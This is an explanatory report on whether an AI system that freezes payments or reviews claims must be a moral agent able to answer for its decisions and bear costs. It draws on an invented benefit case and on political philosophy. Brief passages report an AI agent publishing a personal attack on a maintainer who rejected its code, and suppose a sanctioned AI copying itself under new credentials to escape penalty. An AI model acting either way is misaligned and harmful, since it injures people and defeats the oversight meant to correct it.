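# Must an AI Overseer Be a Moral Agent That Can Bear Costs?

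## What it means for an AI system to oversee people

An AI overseer is an AI system that watches what people do and has the power to intervene. Intervening means stopping, overriding, penalising or reporting someone's conduct without needing that person's agreement in the case at hand. Governments and companies already run systems that fit this description or nearly do. These systems withhold payments, refuse requests and pass names to investigators. People disagree about what would give such a system the right to do these things. One view is that people rightly accept intervention only from an authority that can answer for its decisions and bear the consequences of its mistakes, and that only a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and deserve praise or blame, can do either.

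"AI oversight" usually means people monitoring and correcting AI systems. This report is about the reverse, AI systems overseeing people. Both can happen at once, since an official may supervise a program that supervises the public. In such a case, the subject here is what right the program has over the public, rather than how well the official controls the program.

### From advice to penalty

AI systems that oversee people vary in how much they leave for someone else to decide. An advising system gives a person a recommendation, which that person may ignore. A monitoring system records conduct and flags some of it for an official or a manager to review. A blocking system stops an action, such as a payment or a message, from going through. A penalising system imposes a loss, such as a fine or a suspension, for something the person has done.

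The philosopher Seth Lazar treats all of this as power. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he counts surveillance as a direct harm to the people under it, even before anyone acts on what it turns up. He describes blocking with the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's term "technological management", in which the designer makes unwanted behaviour technically impossible instead of punishing it. A chatbot that refuses to draw a celebrity's face is an example. Smart contracts are an example of penalising, because they automatically carry out a penalty clause when one party fails to comply.

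The question of what right an AI system has to oversee people becomes more pressing as it moves from giving advice to making decisions that take effect. People can ignore bad advice, so they will mostly want to know whether the adviser is any good. If a system stops someone's payment, that person has no such choice and can ask by what right it did so, even if the decision was correct.

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 show the range of oversight in practice. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Newsweek, 2026) that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI to analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems. Since January 2026, technology companies in six US states have used tools such as AI to review requests for more than a dozen medical procedures under WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. In autumn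 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families after a computer match suggested that they had left the country.

WISeR shows how hard it can be to tell advice from a decision. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, states that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation for non-payment, which would mean that the software advises and a person decides. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for the US Congress, looked instead at the effect on patients and doctors, and concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR substantially affects their rights and obligations. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Newsweek, 2026) quotes GAO as saying that the notice also "effectively transfers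 decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. A delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. In February CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were still waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, when the agreed limit was three. So a system's label is a poor guide to whether it advises or decides, which depends on what happens to the person if nobody steps in after the system produces its output.

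### The payment-freeze case

Suppose a public agency pays a monthly benefit to about 83,000 people, which comes to about a million payments a year. An AI system reviews every payment before it goes out and can freeze any that it classes as improper without an official's prior approval. It freezes one payment in two hundred, which is 5,000 a year, or about twenty each working day. It also makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers who used to do the job, so nobody can dismiss it as simply a bad system.

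Four parties stand behind it:

- A software company designed the system and trained it on the agency's past cases.
- The agency's procurement office bought it.
- The agency's director deployed it. The director chose to let it freeze payments outright, when it could have flagged them for a caseworker, and set the level of suspicion at which a freeze follows.
- A supervisor watches its output and can lift any freeze. With twenty a day and no other duties, the supervisor has about 24 minutes for each.

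Denise Hallam is one of the recipients. The system links her to a stranger's employment record, classifies her payment as improper and freezes it. She has broken no rule and has no other income. She loses a month's money and falls behind on her rent. Five weeks later the supervisor finds the error, lifts the freeze and sends her the money she is owed.

Lazar proposes measuring power by its degree (how much it can do to a person), its scope (how much of that person's life it affects) and its concentration (how many people are subject to it). The agency's system has a narrow scope because it affects only payments. Its degree of power is high for anyone who lives on the benefit, and its concentration is also high, since 83,000 people are subject to it at once, more than any single caseworker could oversee.

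The HMRC scheme, described in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), is a close real-world parallel. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which matched them against airline passenger records and returned those who seemed to have been abroad for twelve weeks or more. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked the payroll system for signs of a UK job, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Between August and October 2025, it opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment at the start of each.

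The travel data had known faults. They recorded intended trips, so a cancelled trip could look like a departure, and people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland appeared not to have returned. The National Audit Office estimates that 38% of the cases were confirmed as ineligible, while 59% proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check.

HMRC's scheme ran on data matching, which few people would call AI. Lazar argues that the label matters little, because computation and some automation are enough to raise many of the same ethical and political problems. A match had originally led to a freeze, but when HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it sent claimants a letter and gave them a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything. People decide where a system falls between giving advice and imposing penalties, and they can change this without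 altering the underlying technology. In the invented case, the director made that decision.

### Legitimacy, and the belief in it

The agency has the power to freeze Hallam's payment. Whether it has legitimacy, meaning the right to intervene or to rule, is a separate question. Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the study of this belief to the sociologist Max Weber, who considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it had a certain faith in it. Philosophers have mostly wanted a standard that a regime could fail no matter how many people had faith in it, which is why Joseph Raz, for example, distinguishes authorities that merely get their way from those that have a right to rule.

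Perceived legitimacy and the right to oversee can exist separately. A man in a stolen uniform might tell a restaurant owner that he is a health inspector and order the kitchen to close. If the owner believes him and closes it, the impostor has perceived legitimacy but no right to give the order. A properly appointed inspector who acts within the law has that right, even in a town where nobody believes it because everyone is convinced that inspectors take bribes.

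Much of the writing on AI confuses two meanings of "legitimacy": the public's belief that power is justified, and its actually being justified. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, means the belief. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full legitimacy crisis, because people want to know who authorised a system and how they can challenge it, as well as whether it gets things right. His evidence is social media, where platforms gave far more people the means to speak, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set the rules. That is a good reason to expect resistance to the agency's system despite its low error rate, but it leaves open whether the resistance would be justified. Similarly, a survey in which nine in ten recipients were content with the system would not show that it had the right to freeze Hallam's payment.

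Some theorists draw this distinction less sharply. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it. On his view, it is not enough that many of them approve.

### Accountability

"Accountability" is an even looser word. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and many later writers have used this definition. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament,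 an audit office or a journalist. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official "accountable". An official could have this virtue without answering to any forum.

Under the narrow definition, neither transparency nor control is enough for accountability, though both are often mistaken for it. Publishing information does not oblige anyone to defend it before a particular forum. If the agency put the system's code online, Hallam would still have nobody to question. Bovens regards accountability as one form of control among several, and orders or financial incentives can steer an actor who never has to explain anything. The director can switch the system off, but that control does not by itself make anyone account for Hallam's month.

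HMRC's case illustrates each part of the definition. HMRC was the actor, and the National Audit Office was one of its forums. HMRC explained that staffing was a major reason for its decision about the payroll check. The auditors judged that HMRC had suspended payments for more eligible claimants than it needed to. The consequences were mild. The auditors made recommendations, but Bovens observes that audit offices usually cannot enforce theirs and must leave that to parliament. By then HMRC had apologised to claimants and, as of April 2026, had paid 51 of them a total of £3,200 in compensation.

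The auditors also reported that HMRC had never appointed a single senior owner for the scheme, and that staff had taken key decisions at an operational level without enough challenge. Bovens calls this general difficulty the problem of many hands. When many people work on a policy, an outsider struggles to work out who contributed what, and so whom to hold accountable. Hallam has four candidates to hold accountable, besides the system itself.

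The argument about AI overseers separates the two parts of Bovens's definition of accountability, answerability and consequences. Answerability means giving one's reasons and responding to challenge. Scholars have disputed whether accountability also requires consequences. Bovens sides with those who say it does, since the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from "non-committal provision of information".

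His "consequences", however, are too broad for the argument about AI overseers, because they include rewards and a forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. A tribunal that cancelled Hallam's freeze would impose such a consequence, but the actor might lose nothing it cared about. Bearing a cost is narrower, since the actor must lose something that matters to it. The WISeR contractors, for example, can bear a cost because companies want to be paid, and Hanson reports that under CMS's rules a company forfeits its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal. It is fairly easy to see how an AI system could face consequences as Bovens defines them, since someone could overrule or restrict it, but much harder to say whether it could bear a cost.

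### Moral agents, moral patients and tools

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can appropriately praise or blame. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not they could blame it. An ordinary adult is both. An infant is only a moral patient. Hurting a baby wrongs it, but the baby is not to blame if it pulls a lamp off a table.

A thermostat is a tool, meaning that people attribute its effects wholly to those who make, deploy or use it. If it fails in January and the pipes burst, the tenant may blame the landlord, the installer or the manufacturer, but would be confused to resent the thermostat.

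For Lazar, whether the agency's system is a tool in this sense depends on how much control people have over it. If a system only applies rules that someone programmed into it, he thinks it may be just an instrument, and the people who put it in place hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs at a speed and scale beyond the effective control of its designers and deployers, he thinks the system itself may exercise power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises.

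The agency's system fits neither of Lazar's descriptions neatly. The director can shut it down or make it less sensitive, so the agency controls the system as a whole. But the system learned its criteria from past cases, and no one looked at Hallam's freeze before it took effect.

None of these writers infers moral agency from power. Lazar says that the conditions for exercising power are quite different from the conditions for being a moral agent, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their claim as functional and not as a claim about personhood. If they are right, a system can have power over Hallam and still be no more open to blame than the thermostat. Albania has given an AI system, Diella, the rank of minister, but that title doesn't show whether Diella is a moral agent.

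## The accountability argument and its premises

The view that only a moral agent could rightly oversee people is easiest to examine as a series of separate claims:

1. An intervention is legitimate only if those subject to it can hold the intervening authority to account.
2. To hold something to account is to make it answer and, if the answer fails, bear a cost.
3. Only a moral agent can answer and bear a cost.
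4. So an AI overseer is legitimate only if it is a moral agent.
5. Present AI systems are not moral agents, so none is a legitimate overseer.

This accountability argument does not depend on accuracy. It would rule out the payment-freeze system even though that system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. Step 4 states only a minimum condition, so a system could be a moral agent and still lack the right to oversee anyone.

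Premise 2 requires a cost in the narrow sense, so not all of Bovens's consequences satisfy it. Premise 3 is easier to defend than it looks, because if either answering or bearing a cost requires moral agency, then only a moral agent can do both. An opponent has to find something that can do both without being a moral agent.

### The IBM slide

The best-known forerunner of the argument is a slide usually credited to a 1979 IBM training course. On it, the premise "A computer can never be held accountable" is followed by the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision".

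The evidence for the line's origin is thin. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Simon Willison, 2025) traces the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author said it came from internal IBM training and later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, January 2025), an article on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and answers "maybe" on whether AI should make management decisions. That citation adds no independent evidence, so the date and source still rest on a photograph and one person's word.

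Text from another sheet shows through the paper in the photograph. Readers who have deciphered it report a list in which the computer has whatever authority its social environment grants it, but no accountability. If they are right, the course's author thought the danger was that people could give a computer authority.

The slide leaves out why a decision-maker has to be accountable and what accountability involves. The philosopher Trystan Goetze addresses some of this in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. If a human adviser turns down a loan, the applicant can ask for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor or a regulator, who may correct the decision or punish the adviser. An applicant turned down by a computer cannot hold the computer to account in these ways. Goetze adds that better accuracy would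 not solve the problem, because even the most accurate system makes some errors and somebody needs to account for them.

Some management decisions, such as disciplining a worker, are interventions, while others, such as choosing a supplier, are not. Lawmakers have become interested in management decisions that are also interventions. The Office of State Senator Jerry McNerney's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* describes his bill, which would bar California employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. The bill would write the slide's conclusion into law for one kind of decision.

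### Recent versions

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, apply the argument's premises to public agencies like the one that pays Hallam. They hold that a bureaucracy in a democracy is legitimate because its decisions can be traced to responsible people, who answer to elected officials. They think anyone who takes part in such a system must respond reliably to penalties, and that AI systems cannot guarantee this because operators can rewrite or delete whatever makes the systems respond.

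In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) reaches premise 3 by asking what an exam can show. He expects that an AI system could pass a medical student's finals, but he would not let it practise on that basis, partly because patients trust doctors as people who are bound by shared rules and can be punished for breaking them. Jailing a machine makes no sense. Developers can give a forbidden act a very large negative score, and the system may then avoid it. But a person can suffer from losing money, freedom or reputation, and the score does not make the machine experience consequences in that way.

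This shows that a penalty means something different for a machine than for a person, but not that only human suffering counts as a cost. Sifakis seems to need a wider notion of cost, because he wants organisations as well as individuals to carry responsibility for AI, and an organisation does not suffer the way a person does.

In *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, published in Undark in March 2026, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi considers what happens after a decision. The essay appeared after an AI agent had published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, who had rejected the agent's code. Schiavi borrows the idea of "moral residue" from clinical ethics. A doctor may make a justified choice and still feel responsible for what it left undone, because no option satisfied every obligation. On this view, ethics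 includes taking responsibility for what remains after acting. An AI agent can produce reasons and simulate regret, but Schiavi denies that it can truly bear a sanction, repair the damage, apologise or ask for forgiveness.

His point about repair goes too far if he means it literally. An agent that publishes an attack could also take it down, and the agency's system could release Hallam's money. He needs the narrower claim that this would not count as the system making amends. But he does point out that a fine is only one way of answering for a mistake, which premise 2 can easily hide. Hallam got her month's benefit back, but that did not clear her rent arrears, and nobody apologised to her.

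Some practitioners seem to assume premise 3 more than they argue for it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals, looking for conditions that make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They treat the connection between moral agency and cost as a matter of logic, because a sanction has nothing to act on if an actor cannot understand or experience consequences. Their interviewees were often blunter, like the engineering manager who said, "We cannot put an algorithm to jail." The researchers coded eight interview passages that said an actor could not be sanctioned but gave no basis for the claim, and they found no such passages in the papers.

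Medsker and Virmani (2026) support premise 5 in *The accountability vacuum*. They point out that engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step, while Kant used autonomy to mean the capacity to give oneself moral law. They say no current AI system has that capacity. Philosophers disagree more about future systems. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides them into those who think a sufficiently complex AI system could have the capacities for moral agency, and sceptics who argue that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. A philosopher who believes AI will one day be a moral agent could still accept premise 5 today.

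Sifakis, Schiavi, and Schmitz and Bryson all deny that an AI system can answer for its decisions and bear the consequences, and infer that people must do so for it. The slide's author went further and inferred that the computer must not decide at all. Such different conclusions can be drawn from much the same premises largely because of how premise 1 is worded.

### What people accept and what they should accept

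Premise 1 could be a psychological claim that people tolerate interventions only from authorities they can hold to account. Sifakis reasons similarly when he derives the legitimacy of institutions from people's confidence that the system is just and its rules are fairly enforced. The premise could also be a normative claim that an authority nobody can hold to account has no right to intervene, however content people are with it. The common phrase "people rightly accept" conflates the two claims.

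Suppose that most of the agency's recipients would accept freezes from the system even if they had nobody to complain to. If premise 1 is a claim about psychology, it is then false, at least for this agency, and the argument fails. If it is a claim about what the agency owes recipients, their acceptance doesn't refute it. Now suppose that most recipients object. The psychological claim is then more plausible, but the director can reply that the recipients are mistaken about what the agency owes them.

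The psychological claim also cannot establish step 4. If people's acceptance depends on believing that they can hold an authority to account, a system only has to seem accountable. In the Matplotlib incident, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, and Nguyen and colleagues report that these came mainly from discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. His estimate is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers can side with a system that presents its own case well. A payment system that sent Hallam a fluent explanation and an apology might win her acceptance without being a moral agent. Step 4 therefore needs premise 1 as a claim about right.

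### Whose authority it is

"The intervening authority" is ambiguous too. It might mean the AI system that froze Hallam's payment, or the agency that installed it.

If it means the system, Hallam must be able to make the system itself answer for the freeze and bear a loss. Perhaps the system can show her the employment record that triggered the freeze, but it loses nothing when the record turns out to be a stranger's. If premises 2 and 3 hold, her freeze was illegitimate, and so were the other 4,999 that year, including every one that stopped a real fraud. The supervisor's power to lift a freeze would not change this.

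This reasoning would also count simpler machines as illegitimate authorities unless something sets the system apart from them. A station turnstile stops a passenger whose ticket has expired without needing her agreement, and she cannot hold it accountable. Yet hardly anyone would call the turnstile an illegitimate authority, because the authority belongs to the railway company. To reach step 4, the argument needs the extra premise that an AI overseer is itself the authority and not merely the means by which someone else exercises authority. Lazar's view that some systems may exercise power themselves gives this premise some support, though the agency's system only partly fits his description.

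If the authority is the agency, recipients must be able to make the agency answer and pay. That is at least possible, because a court or legislature can question the director, the agency can compensate people from its budget, and officials can lose their jobs. Premise 3 then implies that the agency must be a moral agent or have moral agents who answer for it. None of the premises requires the software to be a moral agent, so the step to 4 fails. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog that bites someone, in which case the victim sues the owner.

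Hallam's freeze might still be illegitimate. Nobody had to explain the decision to her, and nobody bore a cost for her arrears. If she had no way to make the agency explain itself or bear a cost, the agency fails premise 1, and it would fail in the same way if a careless clerk had frozen the payment.

An organisation can also exploit the ambiguity by telling legislators that it remains accountable for everything its software does, then telling someone like Hallam that the system made the decision. Schiavi calls the second move "responsibility laundering". Medsker and Virmani similarly complain that the word "autonomous" draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it.

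### Three ways out

One could reject step 4 by denying that legitimacy requires accountability. The agency's system wrongs fewer people than the caseworkers did, so recipients as a group are better off with it, and perhaps that is enough to give the system the right to intervene. The obvious reply is Goetze's point about accuracy. A lower error rate gives the agency a good reason to prefer the system, but Hallam's case is one of the remaining errors, and it is not clear why other people's better treatment should determine what anyone owes her.

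One can also demand accountability but deny that it requires a moral agent. Masley takes this position in reply to the IBM slide in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He grants that nobody can socially punish a computer, but he regards punishment as a clumsy way to improve behaviour. People can watch a computer constantly and reprogram it at the first sign of trouble, which would be a monstrous way to treat an employee. This is a good argument that computers can be easier to correct than people. It is less clear that the argument concerns accountability, because it replaces answering for harm and bearing a penalty for it with control. Reprogramming the agency's system might protect next year's recipients, but it would not give Hallam an explanation or penalize anyone for what happened to her.

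*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) accepts that an overseer must be able to bear costs but disputes that AI systems cannot. If AI systems could own property, they would have something to lose, and sanctions could deter them as they deter companies. The paper also notes a serious practical obstacle, which is that a sanctioned system might copy itself and continue under new credentials. A different objection is that some AI systems are already moral agents, which would defeat premise 5 but leave step 4 in place.

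The remaining option is to accept that overseers need accountability and that AI cannot supply it, and to hold people and institutions accountable instead. Schmitz and Bryson treat AI as part of a bureaucracy's structure, like its rules and procedures, and require that the officials who rely on it can check that it works. Schiavi would have a publicly named person authorise what an AI agent may do, keep the power to stop it, and answer for it even when it exceeds its permissions. In the payment-freeze case, that person would more plausibly be the director than the supervisor, who never chose to let the system freeze payments.

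Naming someone inside the agency would not by itself let Hallam hold that person to account. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds the human in charge of an AI agent morally answerable for it. It adds that the people the agent affects need recognised standing to contest the agent's actions, and the resources to do so. Hallam would need somewhere to take her complaint and the means to pursue it during a month without income.

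## Whether rightful authority must answer to those it governs

As a claim about what makes authority rightful, premise 1 has a serious alternative, which is that an authority earns its right to intervene by performing well, whether or not people can hold it to account.

### Authority as a service

The best-known version of this view is the service conception of authority, which the legal philosopher Joseph Raz revisited in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one party normally has authority over a person if she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating that party's directives as binding than by deciding for herself. Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than making up one's own mind about it. Choosing whom to marry would presumably fail that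 condition.

Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of a speed limit. A driver already has reasons to drive safely. Over many journeys, she will probably follow those reasons better by keeping to the posted limit than by judging the fastest safe speed on each road herself, so the limit replaces her own estimate. She does not need to know how anyone chose the limit or be able to punish them if it is wrong. The thesis also does not require the authority to be a person, which is why it gives an AI overseer its best chance of having rightful authority.

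Suppose that 7,500 of the agency's million payments a year are improper. The caseworkers used to stop 1,500 of those, miss the other 6,000 and wrongly stop 1,000 proper payments, for a total of 7,000 mistakes. The system catches 4,500, misses 3,000 and wrongly freezes 500 proper payments, for a total of 3,500. It makes half as many mistakes and puts half as many people in Hallam's position.

But Raz compares an authority with the people subject to it, not with whoever did the job before. If those people are the agency's staff, the system does well. They have a reason to pay everyone who is eligible and nobody else, and they would comply with it better by following the system than by reviewing payments themselves. The recipients have a reason to take only what they are entitled to, but following the system would not help all of them do that. Someone who has misunderstood how part-time earnings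 count might do better by following it. So might someone who is knowingly cheating, because he has the same reason and is ignoring it. But Hallam knows whether she has a job better than a program that works from employment records, so she would do worse by deferring to it. Raz accepts that an authority can bind one person but not another.

A more basic difficulty is that a freeze is not a directive, because it stops Hallam's money without telling her to do anything. Raz separates authority from the justified use of force. He says that if he knocked out people with a dangerous disease and locked them up to protect the public, he might be justified, but he would not be exercising authority over them. So even if the system passed his test for every recipient, the agency would still need some other justification for the freeze, such as protecting public money.

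Raz also requires that people could know that an authority meets his conditions. Star and Delmas illustrate this with two advisers. One is a stranger who has secretly gathered highly accurate information about someone and gives them a life-changing instruction. The other is a coach whom the same person hired to do exactly that. Most people would say that the stranger has no authority, however good his information is. Star and Delmas think Raz can explain this, because the person has good grounds to trust the coach and none to trust the stranger. They worry, however, that Raz requires too little when he asks only that people *could* know that his conditions are met.

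For most of the 83,000 recipients, the payment system is much more like the stranger. On Raz's view, the agency could improve matters by publishing independently checked error rates. *Authority and Expertise* raises the further problem that people gain nothing by following an expert if working out what the expert requires is no easier than acting on their own reasons. If a freeze notice is harder to interpret than the eligibility rules, a recipient might as well read the rules.

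Published error rates are not accountability, though, so if Raz is right, premise 1 is false as it stands.

### The standing to make demands

The philosopher Stephen Darwall thinks Raz relies on the wrong kind of reason. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), he argues that the advantages of treating someone as an authority cannot make that person one, because genuine authority entails that others are accountable for complying with it.

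One of Darwall's counterexamples is an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do well to treat this as a binding order. Darwall denies that this gives the clock authority over the owner, or that anyone could blame the owner for disobeying it, because a clock has no standing to give orders or hold people to account.

The example rests on a general claim about four ideas: the authority to make a demand, a valid demand, the reason such a demand creates, and accountability to whoever makes it. Darwall thinks that each of these implies the others and that nothing outside the four, including expertise and good results, can establish any of them. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can demand that he move because it is her foot, and she needs no expertise to do so.

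This supports premise 1 less than it appears to, because it makes the subordinate accountable to the authority. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a review of Darwall's book, uses the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, the private is accountable to the sergeant and would in some sense wrong the sergeant by refusing, whereas premise 1 requires the sergeant to be accountable to the private.

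To reach that conclusion, Darwall needs his further claim that anyone who makes a demand must presuppose that both parties share a basic authority, competence and responsibility as free and rational agents. The private can then make claims on the sergeant too. If this is right, it supports more than premise 1, because an AI system that lacked this competence could not have authority over Hallam at all, whatever complaints procedure the agency attached to it. The agency's officials could still make demands of her, since they have that competence.

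Star and Delmas side with Raz. They imagine a teacher who knows exactly what is best for an adult student, and a student who has good reason to believe this. They think the student ought to follow her, whether or not anyone could blame him for refusing. If that is right, they see no reason to deny authority even to an alarm clock, provided it reliably helps people do what they already have reason to do.

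This reply is fair when the order affects only the person who receives it. The sleeper who ignores the clock mostly harms himself, and Star and Delmas complain that Darwall gives no good reason to exclude such cases. A benefit payment is different because it concerns what Hallam and the public owe each other, and Darwall's account is most convincing when it deals with rights and complaints of this kind. Raz himself answers that he and Darwall are working on different problems. He wants to explain how governments and parents can impose new duties, and he takes Darwall to be explaining who may demand that people perform the duties they already have.

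### Being right and being boss

The political philosopher David Estlund makes a less demanding objection to rule by the accurate in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He says that a state has authority if its commands create duties, and legitimacy if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. Hallam's freeze raises the question of legitimacy, because the agency enforced a decision without requiring her to do anything.

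Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from expertise. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patients, but her right to operate comes mainly from their consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, and Estlund objects to using expertise as a substitute for that consent. He argues that a political justification has to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and reasonable people may doubt that the experts are experts. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not coerce atheists on that basis. Some objections do not count, however, so a person who believes his own race should rule the others cannot veto a justification by rejecting equality.

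Estlund made the same point against the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), in a debate over whether economists should have more votes. Caplan replied that majorities also boss people around. Estlund agreed, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), that some bosses are legitimate, but he thought they needed a better justification than knowing best.

The agency might say that its system is not like Caplan's economists. Fabienne Peter observes in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Whether Hallam had a job is not one of those issues, and anyone could test the system's record. But that record cannot settle how many eligible people the agency may cut off to stop fraud. The agency currently accepts 500 wrongful freezes for 4,500 correct ones. A welfare lawyer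 and a finance minister could reasonably disagree about that ratio, and the system's accuracy does not determine who should set it.

Estlund thinks accuracy matters. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong. A jailer may not release a convicted man because he privately thinks the man is innocent. Verdicts have this force partly because trials tend to reach the truth, and even a fair coin toss would lack it. But Estlund wants the most accurate procedure among those acceptable to every qualified point of view, which may not be the most accurate one available.

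On this account, legitimacy depends on the procedure. Hallam's freeze was a mistake, but that alone did not make it illegitimate, nor is the system legitimate just because it outperforms the caseworkers. Estlund imagines a taxpayer who must pay more than is just, under a law passed after a debate in which others heard and answered his objections. Estlund thinks the law still binds him. Hallam had no such hearing before the agency stopped her money.

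Still, a procedure can be acceptable without its decision-makers being accountable. Jurors in England and the United States deliberate in private, normally give no reasons and face no penalty for an honest mistake. A jury trial is accountable because of safeguards outside the jury, such as the public hearing, the judge's directions and the appeal. Estlund's argument shows that accuracy is not enough for rightful authority, but it does not show that decision-makers must themselves answer for their decisions and face penalties for their mistakes.

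Estlund takes much of this from John Rawls. According to Rost's summary in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rawls's principle of legitimacy holds that political power is legitimate only when those who hold it act under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Citizens must also be able to follow the reasons officials offer for using that power.

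Rawls's principle applies to the basic rules rather than to each decision, so it does not require Hallam to agree with her freeze, but it does give her a way to object to the rules behind it. Rawls counted a basic social minimum among the essentials, and a reasonable citizen could refuse to endorse rules that let an agency remove a household's only income for five weeks without explanation. The agency might meet that objection by giving reasons, hearing urgent appeals and paying people while it checks. None of these steps requires anyone to suffer a loss. Rawls therefore supports the answerability half of accountability much more directly than the half that involves bearing a loss.

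### Accountability as one standard among several

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, writing in 2006 about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, doubt that accountability is enough to make an institution legitimate, because an institution may be fully accountable to the wrong people. A development bank can answer to the governments that fund it, by standards those governments chose, and still ignore the people whose villages its dams flood. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also want outsiders to be able to contest the terms of accountability, including who gets to hold the institution to account and for what.

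They also ask whether an institution avoids serious injustice, whether it brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and whether its conduct matches its stated procedures and goals. They weigh these considerations together, so an institution's claim to legitimacy can be stronger or weaker. The payment system would do well on benefits because it halves mistakes. It would do worse on following its stated procedures if the agency had promised that a supervisor would correct errors promptly, since Hallam waited five weeks. This approach is more forgiving than premise 1, under which no benefit can make up for missing accountability.

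Lazar is less forgiving about the power to govern. He argues that one person's power over another raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination even when it is used well. Good results may outweigh these objections, but he thinks they can fully answer them only if the right people also use the power in the right way. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built a contact-tracing system for phones that protected privacy but could not support manual tracing by health officials. Lazar says this decision was not the companies' to make, even if they struck the right balance.

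His standards for using power in the right way include consistent treatment, a chance to understand and contest decisions, and the possible dismissal of those who persistently misuse their position. These standards come close to premise 1, and they lead him to doubt whether an automated authority could be justified. He cautiously suggests that anyone who enforces rules with very complex and inscrutable machine learning may be "constitutively prevented" from meeting them.

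The doubt depends on how inscrutable a system is. The payment system could show Hallam the employment record that led to her freeze, and she could say that it belongs to someone else. That would be enough to contest this decision, but perhaps not one based on a faint pattern across hundreds of variables. Publishing a system's principles would not fill the gap. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes that the public help write the principles developers use to train AI models, but accepts that even clear principles can leave the reasoning behind a particular decision obscure. He also argues that such systems lack roots in any political community, a problem that a better explanation would not solve.

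### When people can no longer check

Rost, writing in April 2026, asks what happens to all these theories when an authority is far more capable than the people under it. He argues that the theories all assume, without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds, which he calls cognitive comparability. Rawls's citizens must be able to follow the reasons they hear, and Raz's subjects must be able to judge an authority's track record.

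Central banks show how the assumption works. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders with help from staff economists, and replace them through the appointments process. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that these checks would fail together under a superintelligent authority, because each depends on overseers being able to evaluate performance for themselves. Overseers could not follow the authority's explanations, tell whether it had caused the results it took credit for, or be sure that a sanction would hold.

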